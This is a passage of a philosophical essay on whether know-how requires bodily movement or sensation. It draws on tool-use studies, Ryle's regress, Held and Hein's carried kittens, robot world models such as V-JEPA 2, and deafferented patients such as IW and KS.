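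The neurons that responded along the rake fit that description better than those that responded to the whole reachable space. The second group could be responding to what has come within reach, even if the brain does not represent the rake as part of the hand. The monkeys were presumably also paying attention to the far end of the rake, which might account for some of the change.

Maravita and colleagues studied people holding long tools. A flash of light makes it harder to judge a touch on the hand, and it normally interferes most when it is on the same side as that hand. When the participants crossed the tools, so that the left hand held the one pointing to the right, lights on the right interfered most with touches on the left hand. This effect developed only as they used the tools, which is close to Merleau-Ponty's idea that one gets used to a stick by trying it out on a few things.

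Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, reported that using a tool changes how the arm itself moves afterwards, which the work described above had not shown. After people had used a mechanical grabber that lengthened their reach, they moved their empty hands as if their arms had grown. They also pointed as if the arm were longer when they pointed to places on it that the experimenters had touched.

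The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body* reports objections to this interpretation from Michael Arbib, who studies computational models of the brain. He suggested that people who have just put down a tool are less confident and therefore slower. Lucilla Cardinali replied that her participants had been good at the movement from the start. Angelo Maravita, commenting on the study, added that they stayed precise and that only the measures related to arm length changed. These are good answers to the point about confidence, but they do not rule out Arbib's other suggestion, that the participants who pointed to touches on the arm were pointing within an altered space, with no change in how they represented the arm.

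Even if Cardinali and her colleagues are right, their result supports Merleau-Ponty only in part. They define the body schema as a representation that the brain uses to control movement, and they explain the change in movement by a change in that representation. Their experiments make it quite likely that practice with a tool alters the system that guides the body, but give no reason to think that this system works without representations. If anything, the experiments suggest that it uses them.

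### Ryle's regress

The typist's fingers may then depend on some representation of the keyboard, and an intellectualist can go further and say that she knows truths about it that she is unable to state. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought he could show that know-how is not knowledge of truths at all, whether or not anyone can state them. His argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) does not mention the body schema or anything like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives several versions, and the simplest, applied to typing, runs as follows:

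1. When a typist types a word, she uses her knowledge of how to type.
2. Suppose that this know-how consists in knowing some truth about typing.
3. To use her knowledge of a truth, she has to contemplate that truth.
4. Contemplating a truth is also something she does, so it uses her knowledge of how to contemplate it.
5. If know-how is always knowledge of a truth, she now needs a second truth, and has to contemplate that one too.
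6. Contemplating the second truth requires a third, and so on without end, so she never presses a key.

Typists do press keys, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Ryle rejects the second.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in a 2001 paper, keep the second assumption and reject others. They argue that doing something takes know-how only when one does it intentionally. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. People often contemplate a truth without intending to, as when a driver sees that the light is red and brakes. Such contemplation takes no know-how, so the regress stops at step 4. Carl Ginet had already questioned step 3 in 1975. Someone who turns the knob and pushes as she leaves a room shows that she knows this will open the door, even if she doesn't think about it.

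These replies work against the argument as stated, but Brian Weatherson has revived it in a form that does not depend on intention. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot acts intelligently even if she did not decide to remember. Applying the right piece of knowledge to the situation can be intelligent in the same way. If applying it takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of a truth, then she must also apply that truth intelligently, and the regress starts again.

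Intellectualists can answer that checking the blind spot is evidence of the driver's know-how, as rings are evidence of a tree's age, without being guided by it. This blocks the regress but seems wrong, because the driver's know-how surely does guide her. Stanley gives a better reply to an earlier version of the argument, which is that Ryle has the same problem. If using knowledge of a truth is an action that takes further know-how, it is not clear why using know-how should be any different. Ryle could say that know-how is already a readiness to act, so nobody has to apply it, but the intellectualist can then say the same about knowledge of truths. The regress refutes the view that a skilled person must consult a truth before every move, but it does not show whether Ryle or an intellectualist who rejects that view is right.

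### A truth grasped in a practical way

Stanley and Williamson base their positive argument on language. "She knows how to type" looks grammatically like "she knows where the station is", and knowing where the station is means knowing a truth about it. The argument is less persuasive in French, Merleau-Ponty's own language, where "to know how to swim" is *savoir nager*, with no word for "how".

*On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) quotes Stanley and Williamson's analysis of the sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". The sentence is true if there is some relevant way of riding, *w*, such that Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and if she entertains this truth under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something. For example, a man may notice that the person in a mirror has sauce on his tie, but wipe his own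 tie only when he realises that he is looking at himself.

The condition about the practical mode is meant to account for people who know the truth about how to do something but still cannot do it. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives the example of a spectator at the Camp Nou, Barcelona's football stadium, who sees a goal from a free kick. The spectator now knows of a way to score, but a friend can still point out that this doesn't mean the spectator could score such a goal. According to Stanley and Williamson, the spectator knows of the way only from having watched it, while the player also thinks of it practically.

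Many philosophers find this notion obscure. John Koethe suspects that it is circular, because we may only be able to explain thinking of riding practically as thinking of it the way someone who knows how to ride does. Stanley later tried to do without the notion by proposing that the learner has to know that this is a way she can swim in her present physical state, not just after training. Ephraim Glick replied with the case of a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how to swim, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is a way she can swim now, but she would still drown.

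Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the practical mode less mysterious by comparing it with a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations a particular system can carry out, and specifies how to combine them. On her account, someone represents a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can execute. This answers the charge of obscurity. It also implies that knowing how to do something includes being able to do it, which is most of what Ryle's followers wanted. But they can fairly ask what we gain by adding that this ability is knowledge of a truth.

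After brain surgery for epilepsy, the patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. On the usual interpretation, his skill improved while his knowledge of facts about the task stayed the same. Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer point out that HM needed instructions at the start of every session, so he did rely on knowing what the task was. But the instructions did not change between trials, so they cannot explain why he improved. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept that know-how involves more than factual knowledge of this kind. That is a large concession, though other intellectualists avoid it by counting the motor part of a skill as a practical representation too.

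### What the typist refutes

The typist finds all the letters with her fingers but can write down the places of only about 15. If knowing a truth means being able to state it, she is a counterexample to intellectualism. Most intellectualists deny that it means this, and they accuse their critics of confusing knowing how to do something with knowing how to explain it.

Stanley adds that people can always put their know-how into words of a sort. A punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe his technique can still act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The typist can likewise press a key and say, "The J is here." But any one demonstration shows only part of a skill. Pressing J on this keyboard does not show what she would do on another one, and the organist's hour of practice depends on that kind of adjustment.

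The intellectualist also has to say in what sense people believe truths that they would deny. Ball players about to make a catch move their gaze ahead of the ball, but they believe they are watching it the whole time. On Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, they can also believe the truth about their method, because to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would succeed if it were true. By that standard, the typist believes that the J is where her finger goes. But then the macaque with the rake also has beliefs about raking, and "knowledge of a truth" means something very like the practical grasp that Merleau-Ponty contrasted with it. Stalnaker suggests that intellectualism about know-how is best understood as anti-intellectualism about knowledge in general.

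The typist therefore refutes the intellectualism that Merleau-Ponty was attacking, in which she thinks of each key's position and then sends her finger there, but she does not refute the present-day version. Her knowledge of the keys helps her type but is of little use for almost anything else, such as drawing a keyboard or judging the direction from one letter to another, unless she types first. Those tasks take few words, so the problem is not just that her knowledge is hard to put into words. By contrast, someone who knows in the ordinary way that the station is north of the river can use that fact to give directions, draw a map or choose a hotel. An intellectualist who says that the typist knows a truth has to add that her knowledge is tied to one kind of action, as Merleau-Ponty rightly held.

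## Kittens that were carried instead of walking

Practised adults such as Schneider and the typist cannot show whether a learner has to move in order to learn. In 1963 the American psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this with ten pairs of kittens.

The kittens were raised in the dark, and each pair spent three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a bar, while the other rode in a carriage at the opposite end. A linkage moved the carriage to match the first kitten's movements, so both kittens saw much the same changes in their surroundings. The carried kitten could move its legs, but doing so did not move the carriage.

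The main test was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side. The carried kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. These kittens also did not put out their paws properly when someone lowered them toward a surface. The carried kittens caught up after a few days of running free in the light. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop visually guided behaviour.

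Held reasoned that in a stable world each movement has its own visual consequence. When a kitten steps forward, its brain sends a command to its legs and the view expands in a particular way. Physiologists call stimulation caused by an animal's own movement "reafference". Held thought that the brain learns from the correlation between command and reafference. The carried kitten also sees the view expand, but the expansion has no regular connection with anything it does.

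Proponents of embodied accounts of mind made the study famous because it seemed to separate movement from visual input. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, who drew on Merleau-Ponty in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), took it as support for enactivism, the view that perception consists in skilled activity rather than extracting features from an image. Noë (2006) summarizes the idea in *Précis of Action in Perception* as "perceiving is a way of acting". The neuroscience review *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* still presents the carousel as a clear demonstration that perception and action need to develop together.

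*Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that both kittens may have seen the same thing, and that the carried one had simply not yet learned to connect what it saw with commands to its muscles. This is a serious objection to Noë's claim about perception, but a weaker one to a claim about practical knowledge, since a kitten that sees a drop but cannot use what it sees to place its feet does not know how to deal with drops.

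### One eye that walked and one that rode

Held's group tested whether the carried kittens had merely got out of the habit of moving in response to what they saw. They had the same kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. When it later used the eye that had been open during walking, it put out its paws and avoided the cliff. With the other eye it did neither, as Bermejo and colleagues recount. Its legs and its general readiness to move were the same each time, so a general inhibition cannot explain the failure. The kitten may still have looked about less attentively while it was being carried.

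In another experiment, kittens rode first and were then allowed to walk. They needed significantly more hours than kittens that had walked throughout to learn to extend a leg toward an approaching surface. So riding seems to have done some harm, presumably because it taught them that their movements and what they saw were mostly unrelated.

The group also raised kittens that could not see their own paws. These kittens walked about by sight without difficulty, but when lowered toward an edge, they stretched out their forelegs and could not guide them to the right place. Reaching was again specific to each eye. Hein later reported that visually guided reaching cannot develop before visually guided walking, and suspected that eye movements come before both. Seeing where things are may therefore be several skills, each of which the animal must acquire by using it, much as the typist could use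 her knowledge of the keyboard for typing but not for drawing.

### Prisms and wheelchairs

In his experiments on people, Held distorted adults' sight or hearing. In one, participants looked at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways, and had to mark where the corners of a square appeared to be. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves learned to correct for the shift.

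Held then had people wear prisms while they either walked or sat in a wheelchair that someone else pushed. Only the walkers adapted. In another version, participants drove the wheelchair themselves and still failed to adapt, so choosing where to go was evidently not enough. Held's group concluded that the feedback has to come from the behaviour that needs correcting, in this case walking.

Even the apparent tilt or curvature of a line seemed to depend on active movement. Participants wore distorting prisms in surroundings that contained only scattered spots, so they had no straight edges from which to work out the distortion. Afterwards, those who had walked saw lines distorted in the opposite direction, a sign that they had adapted. The effect was much smaller in those who had ridden along the same route.

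These adults already knew how to walk and reach, so adapting to a prism meant adjusting existing skills. The conditions for adjusting a skill may differ from those for learning it.

### The replications

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the results. Bermejo and colleagues cite seven studies that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and two in which people adapted without moving at all. Held's critics argued that a person who looks through a prism sees her hand in one place and feels it in another, and that this discrepancy is the same whoever moves the hand. To adapt, they said, she has to notice the discrepancy and resolve it. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field had concluded that moving oneself helps but is not essential. The psychologist Irving Rock thought that movement mattered only because it lets people register certain kinds of information.

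The kitten experiment was especially hard to replicate. Richard Walk, who had developed the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, wondered whether the carried kittens had paid less attention than the walkers. In 1988 he and his colleagues let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track. Others sat in a go-cart that moved whenever they raised their heads and closed a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not learn to tell them apart.

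The go-cart kittens controlled their own travel, so they hardly count as passive. The kittens that watched the cars are better evidence, because they learned about depth without walking. However, they often moved their heads. When a head moves sideways, near things shift across the view more than far ones, which is one of the best visual cues to distance. Walk's experiment therefore shows that kittens can learn about depth without walking, though they may still need to move in some way.

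The go-cart kittens also contrast oddly with the people who drove their own wheelchairs and did not adapt. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that these participants needed more time because driving a wheelchair is so unlike walking. They predict that experienced wheelchair users would adapt faster, and testing this would be a good way to check their explanation.

### Kohler's goggles

Noë's claim concerns what people see as well as what they can do, and the best-known evidence for it comes from goggles that make the world look upside down. Merleau-Ponty had used George Stratton's goggle experiments of the 1890s to argue that up and down depend on the body's hold on its surroundings. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) tells the history of the later, longer experiments that Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran at Innsbruck. Enactivists took Kohler to have shown that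 the wearers saw the world upright again just when they recovered their ability to get around in it.

Klein (2007) argues in *Kicking the Kohler habit* that Kohler's work does not show this. He also points to a newer study by David Linden and colleagues, in which upright vision did not return when enactivists predict it would. The wearers learned to act competently while the world still looked inverted. If seeing were the exercise of sensorimotor skill, regaining the skill should have changed how things looked.

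An enactivist could reply that the wearers had not yet recovered all the relevant skills. But she would then need a way to identify those skills without waiting to see when vision rights itself. Klein's argument counts strongly against the claim that visual experience depends on sensorimotor skill in this way. It does little to weaken the claim about know-how, because the wearers regained their skills by practising.

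### Starting, controlling and monitoring a movement

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "active". Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three ways of being active: initiating a movement, controlling it while it is under way, and monitoring how it is going. A person can do any of these without the others. The wheelchair drivers initiated and steered their journeys without controlling any steps. The kittens with the toy cars monitored what was in front of them and controlled only their heads.

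Monitoring is the hardest for an experimenter to see. Two of the paper's authors had blindfolded people learn to reach for the source of a sound. Some explored with their own arm, while an experimenter moved the others' arms in a sling. The first group became more accurate, but the second group's results were very mixed. Afterwards, one passive participant said she had practically been asleep, while another had closely followed every movement of his arm. The experimenters could not have told them apart by watching. Differences like this could account for many of the failed replications.

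Bermejo and colleagues count learning as active, in this broader sense, even in a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed and learns to operate a computer through signals from the brain. If directing attention is enough to count as activity, we can't conclude that learning requires limbs just because it requires activity.

The experiments give good support to the facilitating claim that moving oneself helps a learner perceive depth and adapt to distortion. The toy-car evidence counts heavily against the enabling claim if that claim is about walking and depth. The claim is more plausible for particular links between eye and limb, since the kittens that had never watched their paws could not guide them. The experiments cannot settle the constitutive claim, because depriving an animal of movement while it learns can show what it needs to acquire a skill, but not what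 the skill consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) draws the corresponding distinction for perception. Everyone agrees that moving is a means of getting information, but they dispute whether perception depends on action in any further way.

### Machines that learn by watching

Researchers can control what a learner observes and does much more strictly with a machine than with a kitten. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had given a theoretical reason to expect little from observation alone, arguing that systems that only fit observed data can find associations but cannot reason about actions and experiments.

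Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, partly overcame this limit. They simulated systems of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert, and D had no effect on E in any of those records. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where D strongly affected E. The network ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and used it. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than any of the simple rules of thumb used for comparison.

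So a learner can acquire a way of finding things out without having practised it, provided that it can act later. Lampinen and colleagues add that learning by acting can still be much more effective. Their network also had an advantage over the carried kitten, because its records included what the expert did as well as what happened next. It was more like a kitten that rides in the carriage and receives a copy of the commands going to the other kitten's legs.

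The same is true of V-JEPA 2, which Meta built to learn about the physical world largely from video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it in two stages. In the first, the model was trained on more than a million hours of internet video with patches missing, and it learned to predict an abstract encoding of the missing parts rather than their pixels. Such an encoding can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The data for this stage included no record of anyone's actions.

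In the second stage, the researchers kept the video encoder fixed and trained another network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the gripper's position in each frame. People had operated the arm by remote control, and the recordings included failures. The network learned to predict how a given movement of the gripper would change the scene.

To use the system, the researchers show it a picture of the result they want. It then searches for the sequence of actions *a* that makes

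|*P*(*a*, *s*, *z*) − *g*|

as small as possible. Here *z* is the encoding of what the camera sees now, *s* is the state of the gripper, *P* is the predicted encoding after the actions, and *g* is the encoding of the goal picture. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached the right place. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. Given two intermediate pictures, it picked up the cup and put it somewhere else in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with the box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot model trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 0 to 15 per cent of trials on the same grasping and placing tasks.

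According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), earlier models failed at grasping because they misjudged depth. The carried kittens had a similar problem. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed how the encoder learns from images and video so that it kept more spatial detail, and raised the success rate for grasping by 20 points. Better use of passive observation thus repaired part of a deficit that Held would have attributed to a lack of movement.

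*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the largest successor, uses far more robot data. It keeps the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trains the predicting network on 15,022 hours of robot video from 12 kinds of robot, counting each camera separately, with 6,692 hours of recorded action. The biggest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted it in 50 per cent, and picked it up and placed it in 27 per cent. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but RoboJEPA was given only a picture of the final result and had to infer that it must grasp the object first. Performance generally improved with size. Models with at least two billion parameters (adjustable connections) kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

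These rates are not the limit of the general method. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which divides a scene into objects before predicting what will happen to them, reports 86.1 per cent success on a set of robot-arm tasks on which V-JEPA 2.1 achieved 35.2 per cent.

### How far the comparison with kittens goes

V-JEPA 2 did not start, control or correct any of the movements it learned from, yet it can guide an arm by sight to a place it has never seen. This refutes the claim that no learner can acquire visually guided reaching without moving itself during training, but a learner may still need information about how movements change the view. The 62 hours of robot data supplied that information and came from the same model of arm that the system later controlled. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites work that attributes such systems' planning ability to the combination of conditioning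 on actions and predicting in an abstract space.

Watching can reduce how much of this information a learner needs. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that a robot model with V-JEPA 2's video features added was better than the original at putting a bowl on a plate, even though it trained on only a fifth as many recorded movements.

None of this shows how kittens learn. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous video, and a kitten in the carousel had three hours a day. An animal that has to learn quickly may depend on its own movement to learn what a machine can extract from an enormous quantity of other people's recordings. The comparison therefore fits the facilitating claim well, and it suggests that a body may help a great deal.

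The walkers in Held's prism studies corrected for displaced vision by acting and seeing what happened. V-JEPA 2 faces a similar problem because it works out which way the arm will move from the camera image alone, and it makes errors when the camera is badly placed. The researchers, rather than the model, corrected this by trying different camera positions by hand until they found a good one. V-JEPA 2 can make a new plan after every action, but its network stays the same, so it does not learn from a systematic error. By the standard of adjusting to circumstances, this is a gap in its practical knowledge, though continued training on the robot's own attempts might close it.

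Bermejo and colleagues also hold that activity gives a learner its standard of success, since a creature that is trying to do something can tell when it has failed. The walking kittens chose the shallow side without a goal picture, but V-JEPA 2 gets its standard from one, which a person has to provide.

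## People without touch, body sense or hands

The carried kittens in Held and Hein's experiment could not choose where they went, but they could feel their legs. Some people cannot feel their limbs, and others were born without arms. What these people can and cannot do helps to show which parts of the usual body a person needs for practical knowledge.

### Ian Waterman

Ian Waterman, whom researchers usually call IW, was 19 when he caught a fever that doctors never identified. McNeill, Quaeghebeur and Duncan (2010) report in *IW* that it probably set off an immune reaction. From the neck down, he lost touch and proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are and how they are moving without looking. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves to his muscles were unharmed. Yet when he woke after three days, his limbs moved without his control, and he could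 not sit up, feed himself or handle things.

To help readers imagine this, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher suggests putting both hands under a table, then opening one and stretching out a finger of the other. You would know what each hand was doing, but IW would know only that he had tried to move them.

IW learned to move again by watching his limbs and planning each action. In OUPblog's *Movement without touch*, the neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole writes that he could scarcely believe IW when they met in the mid-1980s, because IW had walked to the clinic and was sitting there calmly. IW cooks and dresses himself, but everything he does, even sitting, takes attention. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that a head cold sends him to bed: "If he cannot think, he cannot move." He also loses control of his limbs in the dark.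 By his mid-sixties he was using a wheelchair.

Merleau-Ponty rejected the idea that skill is thought directing a mechanical body, and IW probably comes as close to fitting that description as anyone could. IW's success counts against the view that a person has to feel his limbs to act skilfully. But the effort he needs suggests that Merleau-Ponty was right about ordinary action, since healthy people can stay in a chair without concentrating, even when they have a cold.

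Even IW does not control his movements entirely by thought. He decides where his hand should go and watches whether it gets there, but he does not decide how far to contract each muscle. Something other than thought turns the decision into a movement, and he may well have acquired it before he fell ill.

### Body image and body schema

Gallagher and Cole (1995), in *Body Image and Body Schema in a Deafferented Subject*, explained IW's recovery by distinguishing the body schema from the body image. The body image is how people perceive, think of and feel about their own bodies, including their conscious judgements of where a limb is. Healthy people mostly use the schema to control movement and the image to report on their bodies. Gallagher and Cole proposed that IW's body image had taken over some functions of his body schema.

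An experiment on mental rotation fits this proposal. When people have to picture a hand turned to a new angle, the position of their own hands usually influences them. *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* reports that IW's posture made no difference to his answers, even when he could see his hands, and that he was more accurate than the comparison group. He seems to have solved the problem by picturing a hand without imagining moving his own.

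How substantive the proposal is depends on how a body schema is defined. In *Body schema and body image*, de Vignemont (2009) points out that some researchers define the schema purely by its function of guiding action, while Gallagher also requires it to work outside consciousness. If only the function matters, then IW's visual monitoring is his body schema, and he has replaced only its source of information. If the schema must also work outside consciousness, he has lost most of it. Merleau-Ponty's notion of a mostly unnoticed grasp of one's posture is closer to Gallagher's definition.

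On that definition, IW can cook a meal even though he lacks most of what Merleau-Ponty took such know-how to consist of. A defender of the constitutive claim could answer that IW has a different kind of knowledge, namely how to supervise his hands while he cooks. But he does make the meal, and in good light he adjusts when something slips. He knows how to cook, although his knowledge is fragile and narrower than other people's because it fails him in the dark or when he is ill.

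IW's gestures are an exception to this effort. When he cannot see his hands, he can barely handle objects, yet the gestures he makes while talking have seemed to stay in time with his speech. Cole, Gallagher and McNeill (2002), in *Gesture following deafferentation*, conclude that gesture is part of language and not just another use of the system for handling objects. They connect this with Merleau-Ponty's view that speaking helps to accomplish a thought rather than reporting one already complete.

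Pouw, Harrison and Dixon (2022), in *The importance of visual control and biomechanics*, consider a more mechanical explanation. A sweeping arm disturbs the posture of the head and affects the voice, and IW can presumably still sense both. If he uses these effects to keep time, his gestures depend on feedback from the body after all. Keeping a gesture in time with a word also takes much less precision than picking up a cup, so one would expect that ability to survive best.

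### KS, who has never felt her body

IW had 19 years of ordinary movement to draw on. KS was born without the nerve fibres that carry sensation from the body, and has always relied on sight, hearing and her sense of balance. In *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*, Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) compared the two when IW was 66 and KS was 40. Each had a comparison group of seven healthy people of about the same age.

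IW and KS differ greatly in what they do with their hands. On a questionnaire about 18 everyday manual tasks, a healthy adult would score 36. IW scored 34 and KS scored 10, though she answered only 14 of the questions. On the ability scale calculated from these answers, IW is further from normal than his raw score suggests, at 4.2 against a healthy adult's 6.4, and KS is at −0.9. She eats with a spoon held in her whole hand and can pick up a playing card between finger and thumb, but she does not cut up food, do up buttons or brush her teeth. The researchers were surprised that KS, a law school graduate, did not know the names of her fingers.

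Miall and colleagues first tested how well the participants knew the shape of their hands. They showed each person 15 photographs of their own hand, most of them squashed in length or width by up to 35 per cent, and asked which looked right. Healthy people tended to choose a hand about 5 per cent too short for its width. IW and KS gave mixed results that differed between the left and right hands. The researchers later doubted whether this task measures a person's image of their own body, since nobody had checked whether people do equally well with pictures of someone else's hand.

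In a second test, the participants hid one hand under a mirror and used a joystick to move a cursor to where they thought each knuckle and fingertip was. IW and KS could not easily use the joystick without seeing it, so they told the experimenter where to move the cursor. In the next experiment, a screen lifted to show a penny on a table, and the participants said at once whether they could reach it.

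The last experiment tested attention. People usually notice something sooner if it appears near their hand, though they are unaware of this. Participants said "target" as soon as a black square appeared, either close to one hand or beyond their reach. The researchers varied whether participants could see the hand.

| Measure (preferred hand for the first three) | IW | Older comparison group | KS | Younger comparison group |
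|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated finger length, as % of true length | 67 | 36 | 49 | 37 |
| Estimated hand width, as % of true width | 113 | 88 | 119 | 90 |
| Overestimate of reach, as % of arm length | 7.8 | 1.5 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Faster responses near a visible hand | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Healthy people thought their fingers were little more than a third of their real length, while IW, who cannot feel his, gave the most accurate estimates. Miall and colleagues suggest that sensation from the hand distorts other people's image of it, and that IW has built his image from decades of watching his hands as he uses them. KS has no such sensation either, but she uses her hands much less. She put the base of her thumb almost level with her other knuckles, though it is much nearer the wrist.

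The reach results are less informative than they look in the table. IW's error was much larger than his comparison group's, but 31 students who did the same task overestimated their reach by 7.9 per cent, almost exactly as much as he did.

KS and IW differ most clearly on the attention test. KS responded fast throughout, and the square's position relative to her visible hand affected her much as it affected healthy people. When the researchers hid her hand, the effect disappeared. IW's speed did not depend on where his hand was, whether or not he could see it.

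### Vision in place of body sense

Miall and colleagues infer that KS has an unconscious representation of her body based on sight, which they call "visual proprioception". They suggest that as she developed, visual signals took over brain pathways that normally carry signals from the limbs. This could not happen in IW, whose brain had matured with the usual signals, so he had to rely on conscious strategy. The idea, which they describe as speculative, rests on one woman's reaction times over three sessions, and neither she nor IW has had a brain scan that might show such a change.

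Their companion study, *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control* (2021), gives the idea some support. The participants wrote while repeating an audiobook aloud. People who write automatically tend to speed up when something else occupies their attention. KS wrote her name and signature faster, while IW slowed down. The drawing results fit the idea less well, because both of them slowed down most when they drew circles, which ought to need the least thought.

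The two also traced shapes that they could see only in a mirror. IW did well from the start. KS made large errors at first, but after about ten minutes of practice on other shapes, she traced the three hardest original shapes in 38 per cent of her original time and with 42 per cent of her original error. The same practice made IW more accurate but no faster. So KS can learn a new visual skill quickly, although she has never felt her hand move.

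KS therefore seems to have something more like Merleau-Ponty's body schema than IW has, since hers works without her attention. Yet IW can do far more with his hands. A philosopher who treats effortless, unreflective action as the mark of know-how has to explain why IW, who thinks about every movement, can button a shirt when KS can't.

KS's low score could also be due to the abnormal joints and muscles in her hands, her inability to move her last three fingers separately, or how seldom she practises. The comparison therefore does not establish that a learner must feel her hands at some time to become dexterous. KS learned to use a spoon without bodily sensation, so such sensation is not an enabling condition of every manual skill.

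### Judging what someone else is doing

Merleau-Ponty also held that we understand other people's gestures through our own bodies. Many neuroscientists came to a similar view after the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in the macaque brain that respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. According to motor simulation theories, an observer understands an action by unconsciously imitating it.

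Bosbach, Cole and Prinz (2005), in *Inferring another's expectation from action*, tested IW and a woman known as GL, who had also lost touch and body sense as an adult. The two patients watched films of people lifting boxes and judged the weights as well as healthy observers did. Then they had to say whether the lifter had been expecting a different weight, for example because someone had told him that a three-kilogram box weighed 18. A person who expects a heavy box braces for it, and the lift looks wrong when the box is light. Healthy observers saw this easily, but the two patients had great difficulty.

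The researchers also filmed the patients lifting boxes after misleading them about the weight. The Max Planck Society's *What we Cannot Do Ourselves, we Cannot Understand in Others* (2005) reports that healthy observers now failed to read the patients' expectations, because the patients had not adjusted their movements to the weight they expected. Bosbach and colleagues conclude that people read such expectations by simulating the movement, and that they need sensation from their own bodies to keep the simulation working. The match between what the patients could not do and what they could not see is impressive, though it comes from only two people.

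People born without arms are a more extreme test, because they cannot have learned how moving them feels. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms in eight experiments on perceiving, predicting, understanding and remembering arm and hand actions. Despite some variation, they did as well as people with typical arms.

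The five participants also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really was, except when that would put the arm in an awkward position. People usually see arms this way, and researchers had taken it as a sign that observers use their own motor system, which represents what an arm can do. These participants must instead have learned the limits of an arm by looking.

The phrase "people without hands" oversimplifies the case somewhat, since three of the five had hands of some kind. One woman had normally working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, so she could have had plenty of experience with her fingers. But none of the five had the arms needed to play golf or draw a bow.

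### Replies from motor theories

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later revised their conclusion. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people born without arms and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical arms. Participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. Each clip lasted a third of a second at first and got longer in steps until the participant recognised the action. The people born without arms needed a median of 4.3 steps, and the comparison group needed 4.7.

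The result was different when the participants saw only 12 dots of light moving with an actor's joints. Seven of the eight people born without arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, against 14 in the comparison group. For leg actions, they recognised 18 and the comparison group 17. The eighth person, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that simulating a movement helps people recognise it when the picture is too poor for sight alone. In the terms used for learning, experience of the movement plays a facilitating role.

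Defenders of motor theories can also say that these people simulate hand actions with other parts of their bodies. Gazzola, van der Worp and colleagues (2007), in *Aplasics Born without Hands Mirror the Goal of Hand Actions*, had already proposed that they mirror the goal of a hand action with their feet. Vannuscorps and Caramazza object that this gets the order wrong, since an observer has to recognise that someone is drinking before she can call up her own way of drinking. The objection is strong if recognition happens all at once, but weaker if she can guess the goal, call up a matching foot movement, and use that to check the guess.

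Another reply is that people without arms may have developed unusually good vision to compensate, so their success reveals little about everyone else. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that this is possible, but they cite a patient known as JR as evidence against it. His ability to perform actions got steadily worse over three years as the motor regions of his brain wasted away. He had not had a lifetime to compensate, yet he continued to recognise actions as fast and as accurately as healthy people.

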